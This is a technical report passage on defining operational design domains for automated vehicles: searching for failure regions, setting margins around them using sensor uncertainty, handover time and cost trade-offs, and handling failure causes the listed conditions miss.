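After excluding a region or repairing the system, the engineers have to search for failures again. After an exclusion, an algorithm that had concentrated on the excluded region can search elsewhere. A repair can make performance worse in other conditions, so the new search should cover the whole remaining domain, and the engineers should also rerun the old failures to check that the repair worked.

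### Regions the search never reaches

The reliability of an outside-in boundary depends on how well the search finds failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how much the choice of search can matter. They tested a commercial, rule-based truck planner in simulations where another vehicle cut in ahead. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, with a standard deviation of 2 metres lengthwise when the vehicle was 50 metres ahead.

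| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose errors that cause collisions but are as likely as possible. The diffusion-based search repeatedly trains a generative model on the runs with the smallest gaps between the vehicles. Random testing found no collisions, so a team relying on it would have had no failures to cluster. A much simpler driving model collided in 40.1% of random runs, which suggests that a search method can look adequate on a system that fails easily and still find nothing on a better one.

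Adaptive stress testing found the most collisions but was not the best search for mapping a boundary. Warner and colleagues report that it was prone to mode collapse, where all its failures follow a similar pattern. The diffusion-based search found fewer failures, but they were more varied and more likely to occur under the assumed errors. Of its nine collisions, four were unavoidable given the truck's braking limits, and the other five were failures of the planner.

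Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, raise the same concern about searches that optimise several scores at once. They argue that a search should find failures throughout the area where the system fails, because one that finds hundreds in one corner may leave the rest unexplored. A large number of failures is therefore weak evidence that the search was thorough.

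We can calculate the chance that random testing misses a failure region. Suppose the region occupies 0.1% of the domain and the tests are spread evenly across the domain. If the system fails every time it enters the region, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding it. If the system fails there in only 12% of runs, as CAL did in medium rain at night, the same chance requires about 25,000 runs. At that failure rate, a 95% chance of getting the three failures that DBSCAN needed in the example requires about 52,000 runs, and the failures must still lie close enough together. A guided search will usually need fewer runs, but this calculation doesn't apply to it because its tests are not spread evenly.

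In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 and listed coverage as an open issue. They define a critical scenario as one with a potential risk of harm that engineers need to consider explicitly. A search may find many such scenarios without showing how many remain.

### Density, features and shape

Clustering can also miss conditions where the system performs badly if failures there are too sparse to form groups. For example, if each of Sun's percentages is a number of runs out of 100, CAL violated its lane-following requirements in 184 of 2,700 runs. More than half of those 184 runs were in four cells: heavy rain at night, medium fog at night, heavy fog at night, and heavy fog at sunset. A team that excluded only these four cells would leave nine others with violation rates of 5% or more inside the ODD.

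The density of failures also depends on the search. If an algorithm tests one region a thousand times and another only ten times, the first may contain more failures even if the system performs better there. Clustering the failures alone ignores the successful runs, so engineers can reduce this problem by keeping those runs and comparing failure rates between regions.

The next assumption is that failures with the same cause lie close together. Whether they do depends on how the engineers describe them. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) grouped simulated runs by the similarity of the car's path. Accidents formed a separate cluster in an intersection scenario, but in another scenario they did not. Similar paths do not guarantee similar results, because two cars can follow similar paths until one of them hits something.

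Learned features can work well for images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compared many combinations of features and clustering algorithms, and those with DBSCAN did better than the rest. For infrequent causes of failure, the clusters from the best combination had an average purity of 94%, so nearly all the images in a typical cluster shared one cause. But even a pure cluster built from learned features needs a readable description before it can become part of an ODD.

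Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, start with features that engineers can name, such as rain, fog, speed and the distance to other road users. One test suite has 61 of them. They select the features that best separate safe runs from unsafe ones and place the runs on a two-dimensional map, with safe runs towards one end and unsafe runs towards the other. Gaps on the map suggest where to test next. However, the selection depends on failures already in the data, so a new kind of failure could appear among the safe runs. If no recorded attribute separates the new failure from the safe runs, the problem is the attribute list, which this report discusses after the margin.

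Finally, a simple rule works only if the failure region has a fairly simple shape. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) assume that the tester starts with one known failure, there is only one failure region, and the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two failures contains only failures. They acknowledge that these assumptions may be too strong for many practical applications.

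Their method moves outward from the known failure until a test passes, then halves the step and turns back. Suppose a car fails at 6 mm/h of rain and the failure region ends below that. With a first step of 2 mm/h, the tester might find a failure at 4 mm/h, a pass at 2, a failure at 3, a pass at 2.5 and a failure at 2.75. These five tests place the edge between 2.5 and 2.75 mm/h. The method repeats this in several directions and joins the outermost failures into a shape.

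Each step relies on a clear pass or failure. If a learned driver fails only some of the time, the tester would need many runs at every step, as with a covering array. Otherwise, the search would turn back much too early.

Even with clear results, the shape drawn around the failures tends to be too small. If the true failure region is a circle and the tester joins four evenly spaced failures on its edge, the resulting square covers only 64% of it. Six failures give a hexagon that covers 83%. The uncovered parts stay inside the ODD, which therefore includes conditions in which the system fails.

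A region that isn't convex can cause the opposite error. For CAL in rain, the failed cells form an L, with every degree of rain at night along one side and heavy rain at every time of day along the other. If we space the three degrees of rain and the three times of day evenly, the smallest convex shape around the L also includes medium rain at sunset, which met both of Sun's limits. Two simple rules, one for night and one for heavy rain, describe the L correctly. A search that starts from one failure and assumes one convex region would not find these two rules.

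### Why a failure search gives no failure rate

Adaptive stress testing made Warner and colleagues' truck collide in 94.6% of runs because the agent had learned to choose position errors that caused collisions, so this figure does not estimate how often the truck would collide in cut-ins. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which puts the rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence under the assumed errors. Those errors came from a limit in a specification, not from measurements of a real sensor, so even this bound does not apply to real roads.

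Engineers can correct for a biased search if they know how it chose its tests. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in the driving they care about, and q(x) the probability that the search tests them. With n tests, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is

r̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. A failure counts for less if the search tested its conditions more often than they occur in real driving.

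For example, suppose heavy rain at night makes up 1% of the driving, but a search runs 500 of its 1,000 tests there. It finds 100 failures in those tests and 5 in the rest. The uncorrected failure rate is 10.5%. Each failure in heavy rain at night has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure elsewhere has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The corrected rate is (100 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 1.2%.

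The correction only works if the search could have tested every condition in which the system might fail. A region where q(x) is zero contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Mode collapse causes nearly the same problem, because the search becomes so unlikely to test other regions that a few hundred runs may never reach them. If a search changes its behaviour after every test, q has to reflect each change.

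An ODD needs the failure rate in each condition, which is sometimes easier to obtain. If a search chooses only the rain and light, and traffic is sampled in realistic proportions, the share of new runs that fail at a fixed combination x of rain and light is an ordinary estimate of r(x). If the search also chooses the most dangerous behaviour for the other cars, that share overestimates r(x). A team could therefore use an aggressive search to locate possible failure regions, then run separate realistic tests in each before deciding whether to exclude it.

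Road records have a similar bias, because crash reports leave out journeys that ended safely. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* found one set of crashes that often occurred on dry roads in otherwise normal conditions. This may only reflect how much of the driving took place in those conditions. If dry roads account for 80% of crashes but 90% of the distance driven, the crash rate per kilometre is 2.25 times as high on other roads. Excluding the conditions with the most crashes would then remove dry roads from the ODD and keep the more dangerous ones.

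## How wide should the margin around a failure region be?

The failures a team has found seldom reach the edge of the region where the system fails. If engineers exclude only the known part of that region, the ODD still includes some nearby conditions where the system fails. So they exclude an extra band around the known part, called the margin. A margin that is too narrow leaves some of those conditions in the ODD, while one that is too wide excludes more conditions than necessary that the system can handle.

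### A disc in a square

Take two attributes, such as speed and rain, and scale each to run from 0 to 1, so that the domain is a square with an area of 1. The true failure region is a disc with a radius of 0.20. The failures found so far fill only a smaller disc with the same centre and a radius of 0.15. (In practice, the outline of the known part would also depend on the clustering settings.)

| Margin | Failing area still in the ODD | Acceptable area shut out |
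|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% of the failure region | None |
| 0.02 | 28% of the failure region | None |
| 0.05 | None | None |
| 0.10 | None | 7.1% of the square |

In the first row, the search reached three quarters of the way from the centre of the failure region to its edge. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the known disc covers only 0.15²/0.20², or 56%, of the region.

A margin of 0.05 fits exactly only because the two discs have the same centre. Suppose the search was more thorough on one side, so that the known disc touches the true edge there and its centre is 0.05 from the true centre. The same margin then leaves 16% of the failure region in the ODD and excludes acceptable conditions covering 2% of the square. The margin would have to be 0.10 to cover the whole region.

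No sensible margin helps with a second failure region that nobody has found, so the team has to search for it. If the known region is around (0.3, 0.3) and an undiscovered disc of radius 0.10 is around (0.8, 0.8), a margin wide enough to cover both would be about 0.66 and would remove 96% of the square.

### More attributes

A small error in the radius matters much more when there are many attributes. In n dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, which gives these figures for the same three radii:

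| Attributes | Excluding 0.25 instead of 0.20 multiplies the excluded volume by | Excluding only 0.15 leaves this much of the failure region in the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 94% |

Both errors grow, so a team with ten attributes can't solve the problem by leaving the margin out.

These figures assume that the failure region has limits along every attribute, but many readable rules limit only some of them. "No heavy rain at night" restricts two attributes and leaves the other eight free, so a margin around it extends only along rain and light. The excluded volume grows as it would in two dimensions, however many attributes are listed. It is therefore worth finding out which attributes matter to a failure before putting a margin around it.

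### Area is not driving

We calculated the shares above as if every combination of speed and rain were equally common. If instead 90% of the driving takes place in the left half of the square, spread evenly within each half, the effect of the margin depends on where it lies. Excluding the ring between radius 0.20 and 0.25 removes 12.7% of the driving if the ring lies entirely in the left half, but 1.4% if it lies entirely in the right half. We therefore need P(A ∖ D), the share of driving that the ODD wrongly excludes, which we can't calculate from the area alone.

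Engineers can weight the area of a margin by how often its conditions occur, just as they can weight the results of a biased failure search. The weights can change a result noticeably. In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, an image classifier scores 94% or 86% depending on the mix of cats and dogs in the test, and 90.7% with the actual mix in Germany.

Frequency can also guide the choice of the next test. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use it to decide whether learned controllers are safe enough for industrial processes such as papermaking. They pick the test conditions x with the highest value of

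−|μ(x) − h| + β σ(x) + γ w(x),

where μ is the estimated performance, h is the level below which a run counts as a failure, and σ is the uncertainty of the estimate. The weight w is higher for conditions that are more common in the expected operation, while β and γ set the balance between the terms. The search therefore concentrates on uncertain points near the boundary that the controller will often meet. It needed 152 simulated runs, compared with 280 to 320 for the alternatives.

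A driving team could use this approach to narrow the margin where it restricts service the most. The team would have to include severity in the weight, though, or the search would give too little priority to rare conditions in which crashes are especially serious.

### What a distance means

The choice of scale affects a margin just as it affects clustering. If speeds of 0 to 100 km/h and rain rates of 0 to 10 mm/h are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.05 means 5 km/h of speed or 0.5 mm/h of rain, although nobody has shown that these two steps are equally risky.

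Light is a more extreme example. Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measure it on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 120,000 lux in their patent *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*. A margin of 0.05 of that range is a factor of about 2.3, so if the failure region ends at 10 lux, the margin extends to about 23 lux. On a linear scale, 0.05 of the range is 6,000 lux, and the margin would exclude many overcast days.

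*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* measured how the choice of kernel widths affects its method, where presetting the widths amounts to choosing a unit of length. On one invented domain, the regions drawn with preset widths had overlap scores of 0.19 to 0.29 with the true region, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 when the widths came from the spacing of the data.

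### Three reasons for a margin

In the disc example, the margin allowed for uncertainty about where the failure region ends. More tests reduce this uncertainty, so the margin can narrow as testing continues. Engineers also need a margin for errors in sensing the conditions and for the time the car needs to leave, and more tests of the driving system don't reduce either of these.

Even if engineers knew the boundary exactly, the car would have to determine from its sensors which side of it the current conditions are on. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, reports that detecting an ODD requires specifying what to detect and how accurately. ISO/IEC Guide 98-4 (2012), on measurement uncertainty, describes the general remedy, which is to set an acceptance interval for measured values with limits that balance the risk of accepting something bad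 against the risk of rejecting something good.

For rain, this means setting the limit for the sensor reading below the true limit:

reading limit = true limit − z · u,

where u is the standard error of the sensor and z depends on the accepted risk. Suppose the true limit is 4 mm/h, u is 0.5 mm/h and the accepted risk is 5%, so that z is 1.645. The car should then treat any reading above 3.18 mm/h as outside the ODD. If the sensor errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is:

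| True rain | Chance that the car treats it as inside, with the reading limit at 4 mm/h | The same, with the limit at 3.18 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mm/h (acceptable) | 84% | 26% |
| 4.5 mm/h (not acceptable) | 16% | 0.4% |

The lower limit almost removes the dangerous error, but the car now refuses to drive in acceptable rain about three times out of four. With a sensor error of 0.1 mm/h, the reading limit could be 3.84 mm/h. Buying a better rain sensor may therefore extend the usable domain more than retraining the driving model.

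The third reason is that handing over control takes time. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. If the person in the car gets 10 seconds to take over at that speed, the car has to start the handover at least 361 metres before a construction site that lies outside its ODD.

Sensors with a range of 150 metres, the minimum mentioned earlier for this speed, would give the car only about four seconds, so it needs a map or some other advance warning. According to an introduction to the regulation on MarkLines, the system must also be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. Braking at 4 m/s² would take another 163 metres.

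Weather has no fixed location, so the margin has to be in the units of the attribute:

margin for leaving = rate of change × time needed.

If rain increases by 1 mm/h every minute, a margin of 0.17 mm/h covers 10 seconds. But a car can also drive into a shower where the rain increases by 10 mm/h over one kilometre. At 130 km/h, it would meet an increase of 3.6 mm/h in 10 seconds, which is nearly all of a 4 mm/h limit.

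Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that SAE's standard lets a system operate briefly outside its ODD after a rapid change in the environment. But this permission doesn't make the car any better at driving in a sudden downpour.

Brettin and colleagues also warn that a manoeuvre meant to minimise risk can itself be unsafe. Several members of the same group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line. Under their assumptions, this was unsafe because of the vehicle behind. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that the limit of the domain should depend on whether the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. The excluded margin would then have to consist of conditions in which the car can still carry out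 the manoeuvre, even if it shouldn't continue the trip.

A car may need time to adjust even if it stays in automated mode. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car following another vehicle when it starts to rain. The gap was safe on a dry road but may be too short for braking on a wet one.

German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 65 metres at 130 km/h. If the gap needs to be 50% longer in rain, a car keeping that distance is suddenly 32.5 metres too close. It needs about 12 seconds to open the gap if it drives 10 km/h slower than the vehicle ahead. Fraunhofer derives thresholds for this recovery time and for the car's braking capacity, and uses them to decide whether the car can continue or should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre.

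Adding the three margins together would usually be too cautious. If the errors in the boundary and in the sensor are independent and roughly normal, their margins combine as the square root of the sum of squares. For example, margins of 0.6 mm/h for the boundary and 0.8 mm/h for the sensor combine to 1.0 mm/h, rather than the 1.4 mm/h from adding them. The margin for leaving has to be added in full, because the car needs that time whenever it leaves the domain.

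The document that states the ODD needs to include only the margin for uncertainty about the region. The other two margins can go into the software that decides when to begin an exit. If a team puts the sensing margin in both places, it allows for the same error twice.

### A fixed distance or a confidence bound

The simplest way to set the width is to choose a fixed distance for each attribute. The engineers exclude every condition x for which some known failure f satisfies

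Σₖ ((xₖ − fₖ)/mₖ)² ≤ 1,

where mₖ is the margin along attribute k in that attribute's own units, such as 5 km/h for speed and 1 mm/h for rain. This avoids a single distance across unlike attributes, and anyone can check the result. The objection is that the width has no connection with the evidence. It stays the same after ten tests or ten thousand, and it doesn't depend on whether the failure rate rises gradually or very steeply.

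A confidence bound makes that connection. Let r̂(x) be the estimated violation rate, s(x) its standard error, and ρ the limit. The engineers exclude x if

r̂(x) + z · s(x) > ρ.

This is the bound used earlier for single cells, applied to a rate that varies continuously. If the rate increases steadily by g per unit of the attribute and the standard error s is roughly constant, the margin is z·s/g. Suppose the estimated rate rises by one percentage point per mm/h of rain and reaches the 5% limit at 5 mm/h. With a standard error of one percentage point, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.6 mm/h. Four times as many tests would halve it. If the rate rose ten times as steeply, the margin would be 0.16 mm/h.

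One objection is that s(x) comes from a statistical model, which relies on the same smoothness assumption as other ways of filling the gaps between tests. Another is that engineers who apply the bound to the whole domain will exclude the areas they haven't tested, because s(x) is normally large where there are few tests. The outside-in boundary then becomes an inside-out one. If they apply the bound only around known failures, it provides no protection elsewhere.

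The bound can have a lower counterpart as well. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, calculate the highest and lowest failure probabilities, U and L, that are consistent with partial information about a system's inputs. With a limit of ε, there are three verdicts:

- If U ≤ ε, the system is certifiably safe.
- If L > ε, it is certifiably unsafe.
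- If L ≤ ε < U, the information is insufficient.

If engineers could calculate such bounds for each set of conditions, the undecided conditions would form the margin, and further tests could move them to one side or the other. But the calculation assumes that the inputs are statistically independent, and rain and visibility clearly aren't.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to prior beliefs. It considers all the prior distributions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in an upper bound on the failure probability.

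Jang and colleagues also use three verdicts, and a conventional controller replaces any controller whose verdict is undecided. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers their method deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers.

Their formal guarantee is weaker than the 4.4% figure. It allows up to a 10% chance that a controller is both deployed and unsafe, so if the method deployed only half the controllers, up to 20% of those deployed could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. It also covers only a controller's average performance over its expected conditions, which can hide regular failures in one rare condition, just as an average over too large a cell can.

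The method's safety correction can also rule out every controller. The method computes one correction from 500 calibration controllers, adds it to each controller's predicted risk, and deploys a controller only if the total is at most 5%. If 50 or more of the calibration controllers were unsafe but had a predicted risk below 95%, the correction alone would exceed 5% and the method would deploy nothing.

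### A limit on assessed risk

Lee and colleagues object to drawing an area on a map for business reasons, testing it with safety drivers, and then claiming the whole area however often the drivers had to intervene. Their patent calculates a risk for each stretch of road under each set of conditions:

risk = Σᵢ severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × likelihood of failureᵢ,

where i runs over types of object, such as pedestrians and lorries. Severity is the expected loss if the system fails to react properly, which can be an amount of money. Exposure reflects how common the object is there. The ODD consists of the roads and conditions whose risk is below a threshold. The patent also describes separate thresholds for errors in localisation, perception and planning.

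For example, take exposure as the chance of meeting the object on one trip, and set the threshold at $2 a trip. On a motorway, the figures might be:

| Object | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood of failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | $5,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | $1.00 |
| Lorry | $500,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.25 |

The total risk is $1.25, so the motorway is in the ODD even though the car fails to react to one pedestrian in five. The patent notes that poor pedestrian detection could be acceptable on divided highways because exposure to pedestrians is low there. On a city street where half of all trips involve a pedestrian, the pedestrian risk alone would be $500,000.

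This method is useful because it accounts for how bad a failure would be, which a plain violation rate doesn't measure. Setting the threshold below the highest risk the manufacturer would accept creates a margin, whose width depends on how quickly the risk rises.

The main objection is that exposure is an average. If people are walking on the motorway after a breakdown and the chance of meeting a pedestrian rises to 1 in 100, the risk becomes $10,000 a trip, but the road stays in the ODD unless the exposure figure is updated in time. The formula also multiplies three estimates without a confidence bound. If each is too low by a factor of two, the true risk is eight times the calculated risk.

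The result can also depend on how the engineers divide the map. Three stretches of road with a risk of $0.90 each pass a $1 threshold, but a trip across all three has a risk of $2.70. Lee and colleagues also describe applying the threshold to whole routes, which avoids this problem. Under that method, a quiet road may be inside the ODD on a short route and outside it on a long one.

### Harm against lost service

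The fourth way is to put a cost on both errors. If H is the cost of a given amount of driving in bad conditions, and S is the cost of losing the same amount of acceptable driving, the total cost is

H · P(D ∖ A) + S · P(A ∖ D).

The engineers don't know A, but they can estimate q(x), the probability that conditions x are bad. The expected cost is lowest if they exclude x whenever H·q(x) > S·(1 − q(x)), which is the same as

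q(x) > S/(S + H).

In the disc example, suppose the known disc has a radius of 0.15 and the true radius is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25. If the engineers weight harm and lost service equally, they should exclude conditions that are more likely than not to be bad, so the best margin is 0.05. If they weight harm four times as heavily, the best margin is 0.08, and if they weight it 19 times as heavily, it is 0.095.

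A ratio of 19 means excluding any condition with more than a 5% chance of being bad. A team that chooses 95% confidence, and reads the remaining 5% as the chance that the condition is bad, has therefore assumed roughly this ratio, perhaps without realising it.

The frequency of the condition doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies both losses equally. It does affect the total loss, and therefore how much more testing is worthwhile. Frequency also matters if each handover adds its own loss, since a short visit to an excluded condition can then cause as much loss as a long one.

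The obvious objection is that somebody has to put a price on injuries. The people at risk may also not benefit from the service, such as pedestrians who never use a robotaxi. And if S is high enough, the method will keep conditions that probably don't meet the acceptance criterion. A team can limit this problem by requiring a minimum confidence that the criterion is met, and using the balance of costs only to decide whether to be more cautious than that.

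### What too much caution costs

A wide margin can split an ODD into separate pieces as well as reduce service. Suppose the square contains two failure regions of radius 0.20, centred on (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5). Acceptable conditions connect the lower and upper parts of the square through a gap of 0.10 between the discs and one of 0.05 at each side. An unnecessary margin of 0.05 around both regions closes all three gaps. If the vertical axis is rain from 0 to 10 mm/h, the car then has to hand over every time the rain increases past 5 mm/h, whatever its speed.

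*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes a similar effect on a map, "ODD-Islands", though there the cause is unreliable network coverage for remote driving. When a vehicle is approaching a stretch it can't handle, a remote driver can take over while it is still moving. A remote assistant, who only advises the automated system, needs the vehicle to stop first, which can interrupt both the trip and other traffic. The disruption caused by each gap in an ODD therefore depends partly on which kind of remote support is used.

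Handovers can also use up much of the remaining domain. Suppose a motorway has one excluded spot in every kilometre and each handover takes 361 metres. The car can then drive itself for at most 639 metres at a time, or about 18 seconds at 130 km/h, so few people would use the system.

A fragmented ODD may also cause more errors if people have to keep track of it, as they do with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* lists possible reasons why drivers use automation outside its ODD, including a poor understanding of the ODD and wrong expectations of how conditions will change. Both seem more likely when the domain has many small pieces.

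A single sharp limit can also cause repeated handovers. If the limit is 4 mm/h of rain and successive readings are 3.8, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1, the car crosses the boundary five times although the weather has hardly changed.

A warning before the limit gives people more time to prepare. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* suggests graded warning zones, because its affinity score falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded data. In the earlier example, before the failure at 5 mm/h, the passed tests at 2 and 4 mm/h put the boundary at about 5.2 mm/h. A warning at an affinity of 0.8 would begin at about 4.7 mm/h. But the score measures closeness to the data, so the warning doesn't necessarily mean the risk is rising.

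Warnings alone don't stop the switching. The usual remedy is hysteresis, or setting different limits for leaving and returning to automated mode. Thermostats work this way so that the heating doesn't keep turning on and off. The car could leave automated mode when the reading rises above 4 mm/h and return only when it falls below 3 mm/h. The six readings above would then cause a single handover.

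The gap between the two limits should be larger than the normal fluctuations in the readings, and engineers can also require the lower readings to last a few minutes. They should create the gap by lowering the limit for returning, because raising the limit for leaving would let the car continue in conditions the margin was meant to exclude.

Hysteresis has a drawback too, since after an exit the car stays out of automated mode at 3.5 mm/h even though those conditions are acceptable. It also complicates ASAM's requirement that every situation fall either inside or outside the ODD. Whether automated driving is available at 3.5 mm/h depends on how hard it was raining a few minutes earlier, so the rule for returning to automated mode has to appear alongside the boundary.

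## What if the listed conditions do not explain the failures?

Testing outward and cutting inward both describe the boundary in attributes that engineers chose beforehand, and both assume that those attributes determine whether the system fails. A margin of 1 mm/h of rain, for example, protects people only if rain causes the car to fail. The smoothness assumption also depends on this, because two drives can match on every listed attribute and differ in one that nobody recorded.

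### Good and bad driving in the same cell

CIL, the simpler of Sun's two learned drivers, had a violation rate of 14% under light cloud at sunset and 30% under heavy cloud, even though cloud doesn't hide the road and so should hardly affect lane following. The other driver, CAL, never exceeded 1% in the same conditions. Sun attributes CIL's failures to background textures, which easily disturb the features it extracts from the camera image. If so, cloud is a proxy for something else, perhaps the look of a grey sky behind a row of houses, and CIL might fail on a clear evening in front of different houses. The results can't show whether it would, because all the lane-following runs took place on one stretch of simulated road.

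Rare objects cause similar trouble. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many object detection datasets. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. If the car then predicts that the rider will move at a walking pace of 5 km/h when the actual speed is 20 km/h, the predicted position is off by about 8 metres after two seconds.

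An engineer can add scooters to the list once somebody has noticed them. But Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. An ODD is a coarse description in human terms, which is different from the distribution of the pixels or laser points that the network receives. They advise recording data in many real situations, so that the data include details nobody specified.

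Some failures are caused by a relation between things, such as a child behind a parked van, and a list of conditions can include "child" and "van" without including that relation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues for describing domains by entities, their properties and the logical relationships between them, which is more general than a tree of attributes.

A short calculation shows why an unlisted cause can escape testing. Suppose a share π of the drives in a cell pass a mural that confuses the system. If the violation rate is r₁ with the mural and r₀ without it, the rate for the cell is

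r = π r₁ + (1 − π) r₀.

With r₁ = 80%, r₀ = 1% and murals on 2% of drives, r is 2.6%, and the cell meets a 5% limit. If the operator then extends the service to a district with murals on 30% of drives, the rate in the same cell rises to 24.7%, although the rain, light and road type are the same. Engineers can split a cell that is too large, but they have no attribute to split this one by.

The engineers can still find out that something is missing. Suppose they run the same cell on ten routes, 100 times each, and get 30 violations in total. If the true rate were 3% everywhere, only about one route in 300 would have nine or more violations. If 22 of the 30 occurred on one route, something about that route matters and isn't on the list. They can exclude the route immediately and look for the cause later.

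Strange-looking rules are another warning that the list of conditions may be incomplete. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* lists some of the rules that a decision tree learned for its valet-parking system. If these are read as branches of one tree, then for one range of lighting and sun angle they admit speeds up to 43.79 km/h, exclude speeds from there to 56.64 km/h, and admit higher speeds again if there is little rain. With more rain, they admit visibility up to 2,615 metres and exclude anything clearer (the table gives fog as visibility in metres). This may only be noise from a small number of simulated runs, but an unlisted attribute would have the same effect, for example if the fastest runs happened to be in the emptiest car parks.

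### The case against a human-centred description

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that the problem is more fundamental than a few conditions missing from the list. They accept that a written description of the environment works for an ordinary machine. Engineers build the parts to function in a stated temperature range, a simple sensor can detect when the machine leaves that range, and a human operator understands the environment in broadly the same way as the designers.

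The region where a learned component works is a region of its inputs, which are arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid show an image in which the object detector YOLO v5 labels street art on a building as a bus. No ODD entry for weather or road type would have predicted this error. They argue that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will "at best" prevent a few more failures, and that the effort gives everybody false confidence.

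Their alternative starts with the human description, which engineers use to design and train the model. The engineers then examine the trained model to find where it actually works, and pass the gaps to the safety analysis. They retrain only if a gap is dangerous enough and nothing else in the system can handle it better.

The paper reports no experiment, and the mural shows only that a detector can be wrong, which nobody disputes. Mallak and Maalouf's tests provide better evidence, because one driver did worse in a city by day than at night, which few people would have guessed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision systems for landing aircraft, adds that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating domain. It also warns that the boundary of a whole system's ODD doesn't always match the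 limits of the data that matter to the learned part.

One argument for still using listed conditions is that people have to be able to read the boundary. ASAM wants a defined ODD so that people can establish what a system can and can't do, and it also mentions preventing misuse. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* asks for descriptions that engineers can trace to their hazard analyses and test scenarios, so that they know which work to redo when the domain changes. An authority can forbid driving in snow, but it can't usefully forbid a region in a space of several million pixel values, and a passenger couldn't check before setting out whether the trip would enter that region.

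Ryan and McDermid concede much of this. They call translating the model's internal domain back into real-world terms a substantial challenge, and they admit they are unsure how feasible their approach is. So for now the boundary has to be stated in terms people can understand. Their complaint about the evidence still stands, however, because a regulator who reads "motorway, daylight, light rain" learns where the manufacturer permits driving but not how the system handles murals. It would help if manufacturers also published how much performance varies within a cell, including results for the worst route.

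### Inside the domain but outside the training data

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. The boundary of the training data is different from the boundary of the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows the two boundaries in one diagram. W is everything the system could meet. C, a part of W, is the ODD. M is the part of C that the model's training adequately covers, and B marks patches within M where the model still makes errors.

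Their example is a traffic-sign detector, and it gives three kinds of trouble:

| Region | Example | Testing outward | Searching inward for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ODD, outside the training coverage (C without M) | A rare sign that appears in few training images | Finds it if the tests include the sign | Finds it if the simulator or road records include the sign |
| Covered in training, badly learned (B) | A sign the model missed because engineers tuned it for the best overall score | Can average it away | Has the better chance, because it concentrates on errors |
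| Outside the ODD (W without C) | A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe | Leaves it out without testing it | Finds it only if the search starts from a domain wider than the ODD |

Both methods can find the failure only if the tests include the sign. If a simulator leaves out the rare sign, no search algorithm will produce the failure. Outward testing has an advantage here if the engineers use real routes, because real streets contain signs, murals and scooters that nobody thought to model.

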